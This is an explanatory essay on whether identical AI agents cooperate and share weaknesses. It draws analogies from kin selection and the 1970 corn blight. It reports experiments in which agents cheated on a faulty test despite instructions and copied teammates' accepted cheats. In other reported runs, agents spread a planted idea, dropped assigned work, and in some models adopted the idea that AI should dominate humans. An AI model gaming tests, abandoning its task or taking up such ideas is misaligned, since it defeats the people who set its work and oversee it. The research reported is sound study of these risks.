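Identical agents have another possible reason to cooperate, which does not depend on Hamilton's rule. If two copies reason alike, each can expect the other to make the same choice. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. Let k be the probability that if one player switches from defecting to cooperating, the other does too. A player that switches then gets 2k on average instead of 1, so switching is worthwhile if k is above one half.

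*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result and tests nine models. Nearly all defected in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma when given no information about the other player. Six switched to full cooperation when told that the other player was 100 percent similar. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 mini always defected, apparently because it treated the other player's choice as independent of its own. Philosophers disagree about which of these responses is rational, since one player's choice does not cause the other's.

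This kind of cooperation is fragile. Some models also cooperated when the similarity score came from comparing coin tosses, so someone could manipulate them with a false score. Kundu and colleagues add that exact copies are rare in practice, because they need the same prompt, scaffold and number format as well as the same underlying model.

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had four copies of a model play a game together in which each could contribute up to 10 points per round to a common pool. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 instructed to prioritize the common good contributed up to 2.5 points more when told they were playing against themselves. Copies of Llama 4 instructed to maximize their own gains contributed less when told the same. These are older models, but the experiment shows that knowing about their shared identity can make copies either more or less cooperative.

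### Behaviour that spreads without a mutation

Among biological clones, a new behaviour that can pass to others usually requires a mutation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that AI agents can acquire one just by reading about it. In 17 experiments, 20,111 agents each received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

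Agents running on the same OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, cheated 7 percent of the time when they worked alone. Others worked in teams of 4 or 16 and could open a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. The model's weights did not change, so the difference between honest agents and cheats came from what they had read.

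Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, again with a single set of weights. Each agent saw the previous submissions of six neighbours, without any label, and one planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. This comparison exaggerates the effect if some problems tempted whole neighbourhoods to cheat. The experiments that changed only one line of the record are stronger evidence. For example, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent.

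The cheating spread easily between agents that read the same record, but there is little sign so far that it would last for generations. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70 percent of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent.

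Vaid's agents were not cheats in Hamilton's sense, because they broke a rule that people had set and did not exploit one another. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes something closer to cheating. Six agents worked on a shared programming project, and one of them had a prompt that promoted an idea, such as the welfare of whales, and urged the agent to spread it by message. In some runs other agents took up the idea, passed it on and recorded it in their memory files, and some dropped their assigned work to pursue it. The idea multiplied through the team's effort, much as a cheating mutant multiplies by using its neighbours' iron. In Howe and colleagues' terms, the relevant "gene" was a passage of text that some agents had and others lacked, so it did not matter that their weights were identical.

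Weights still affect how easily a behaviour spreads. In the same experiments, Gemini 3 Flash and two other models adopted the idea that AI should dominate humans, while GPT-5.4 and two Claude models did not. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which Vaid showed it an accepted cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case outside experiments in which undesired behaviour seems to have spread between agents in a swarm, although it is not clear how strong the effect was.

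The prediction that clones cooperate fails for AI agents because it assumes that individuals with the same inherited information have the same interests and that cheats arise only by mutation. Neither is generally true of agents. Verified copying prevents cheats that arise from copying errors, but these were never the main danger. To predict conflict, an analyst has to find out what each copy's goal refers to, which resources the copies compete for and what they read from one another, and an analyst can't learn these things by comparing the copies' weights.

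### The corn blight of 1970

The second prediction is that members of a uniform population share the same weaknesses. To produce hybrid corn, seed companies have to stop one variety from pollinating itself, which workers used to do by pulling off its tassels by hand. A trait called Texas cytoplasm made this unnecessary by making the pollen sterile. (Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and it contains a few genes of its own.) By 1970, an estimated 85 to 90 percent of American corn had the trait.

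Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, had seldom done serious damage in the United States before a new strain began to attack plants with Texas cytoplasm. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, reports that the epidemic of 1970–1971 destroyed 15 percent of the crop and cost a billion dollars, or at least six billion at 2015 prices. Don Duvick, the chief corn breeder at the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred, explained in MPR's *Crop seeds, part 1* (1984) that breeders had not known that this cytoplasm made plants susceptible. The hybrids differed in many other genes, but this did not protect them because they all shared the one that made them susceptible.

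Seed companies had to go back to removing tassels by hand. According to *Maternal Inheritance and Maternal Effects*, a North Dakota State University teaching page, the replacement hybrids also performed less well, but they were resistant and saved later harvests.

### Why copies fail on the same inputs

A model's weights determine the probability of each possible answer to a given input. Two copies that receive the same input therefore have the same chance of getting it wrong, even if they pick their words at random. Suppose a model has a misconception that affects 10 percent of questions. It gets those wrong 90 percent of the time and the rest wrong 1 percent of the time, so its overall error rate is 9.9 percent. Two copies of this model will both be wrong on 8.1 percent of questions, because the hard questions are the same for both. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong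 on only about 1 percent.

Uniformity concentrates failures on the same inputs without changing their average number. If each of 1,000 agents fails on 1 percent of inputs and their errors are independent, about ten agents fail on any given input. If their errors coincide perfectly, all 1,000 fail on the same 1 percent of inputs. An attacker who finds one of those inputs can use it against the whole population.

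Different models also share many errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two related Llama models gave the same answer on 97 percent of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models had more errors in common, so this overlap may grow as models improve.

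Voting among models therefore helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5 percent. Part of this gap arises because the vote includes weaker models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models contains only about two votes' worth of independent information. By the usual formula for averages, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), that corresponds to an error correlation ρ of 0.44. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth less than 2.3 independent votes.

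Copies can also fail together when each reasons sensibly. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), populations of 50 GPT agents chose between two roads. When they read one added sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, they crowded onto the same road, and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Groups of people who read the same tip and warning stayed close to an even split. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports the same pattern in simpler games, where knowing that the other player is a copy helps when both have to make the same choice but hurts when they have to make different ones.

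### Creating variety on demand

Unlike a field of corn, which cannot change its genes in the middle of an epidemic, agents can change themselves faster than most biological populations adapt. One objection to the prediction is therefore that a uniform population of agents can become varied whenever it needs to. How much this would protect the agents depends on what they vary.

Some problems can be solved without changing the weights. If each of the 50 agents had tossed a coin, about 25 would have taken each road, give or take 3.5. Prompts can also help. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune to the spreading ideas. But giving every agent the same warning keeps the population uniform, and in the road example, a shared warning caused the failure.

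Fine-tuning changes the weights, but variants of a common ancestor may keep most of its weaknesses, as the two Llama models suggest. Even unrelated models provide less protection than one would hope. Gorbett and colleagues paired 15 models and measured how often both members of a pair accepted the same false claim, judging by simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. If two models have the same error rate p, both are wrong with a probability of

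p² + ρp(1 − p)

The table applies this formula to an error rate of 10 percent. The two middle rows use the correlations that Gorbett and colleagues found for one type of classifier.

| Pair | Error correlation, ρ | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Copies whose errors coincide perfectly | 1 | 10% |
| Models from the same family | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| Models from different families | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| Models with independent errors | 0 | 1% |

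In the actual data, choosing a partner from another family made even less difference. With this classifier, pairs accepted 9.8 percent of false claims within families and 8.9 percent across them. With a second type of classifier, they accepted 8.4 percent within families and 8.9 percent across them. A partner from another family may make errors that are more independent but also more frequent, which would cancel the benefit.

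Having several variants can protect a population only against weaknesses that the variants do not all share. Suppose that each of three variants has a 10 percent chance of failing in some new situation. If these risks are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 percent. If half of each variant's risk comes from a flaw that all three inherited, the chance that all three fail is about 5 percent, and adding more variants with the same flaw cannot reduce it below 5 percent.

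Timing is the other difficulty with deliberate change, which works best against a known problem. Nobody knew about the weakness in Texas cytoplasm until the fungus exploited it. Existing variety protects against such surprises. Creating variety only after the first failure depends on somebody noticing that failure and on enough agents, or their operators, still being able to respond. If an attack takes control of every copy at once, the agents can no longer be relied on to repair themselves. Stored copies of older or unrelated models would then serve the same purpose as the resistant seed did in 1971.

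Variety also has drawbacks, because variants with different weights are no longer exact copies of one another. Each can still copy itself perfectly, but developers have to test every variant separately, and a repair that works for one may not work for another. In a uniform population, a single tested repair works for every copy. Differences in weights also allow selection to favor some variants over others.

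The prediction that uniform populations share their weaknesses therefore holds for AI agents, and exact copying makes it more accurate. The ability to create variety can shorten a failure but does not reliably prevent one. An analyst can test whether a population's variety is real by giving the variants the same difficult inputs and measuring how much their errors overlap. Counting different prompts, or even different developers, would overstate how well variety protects the population.
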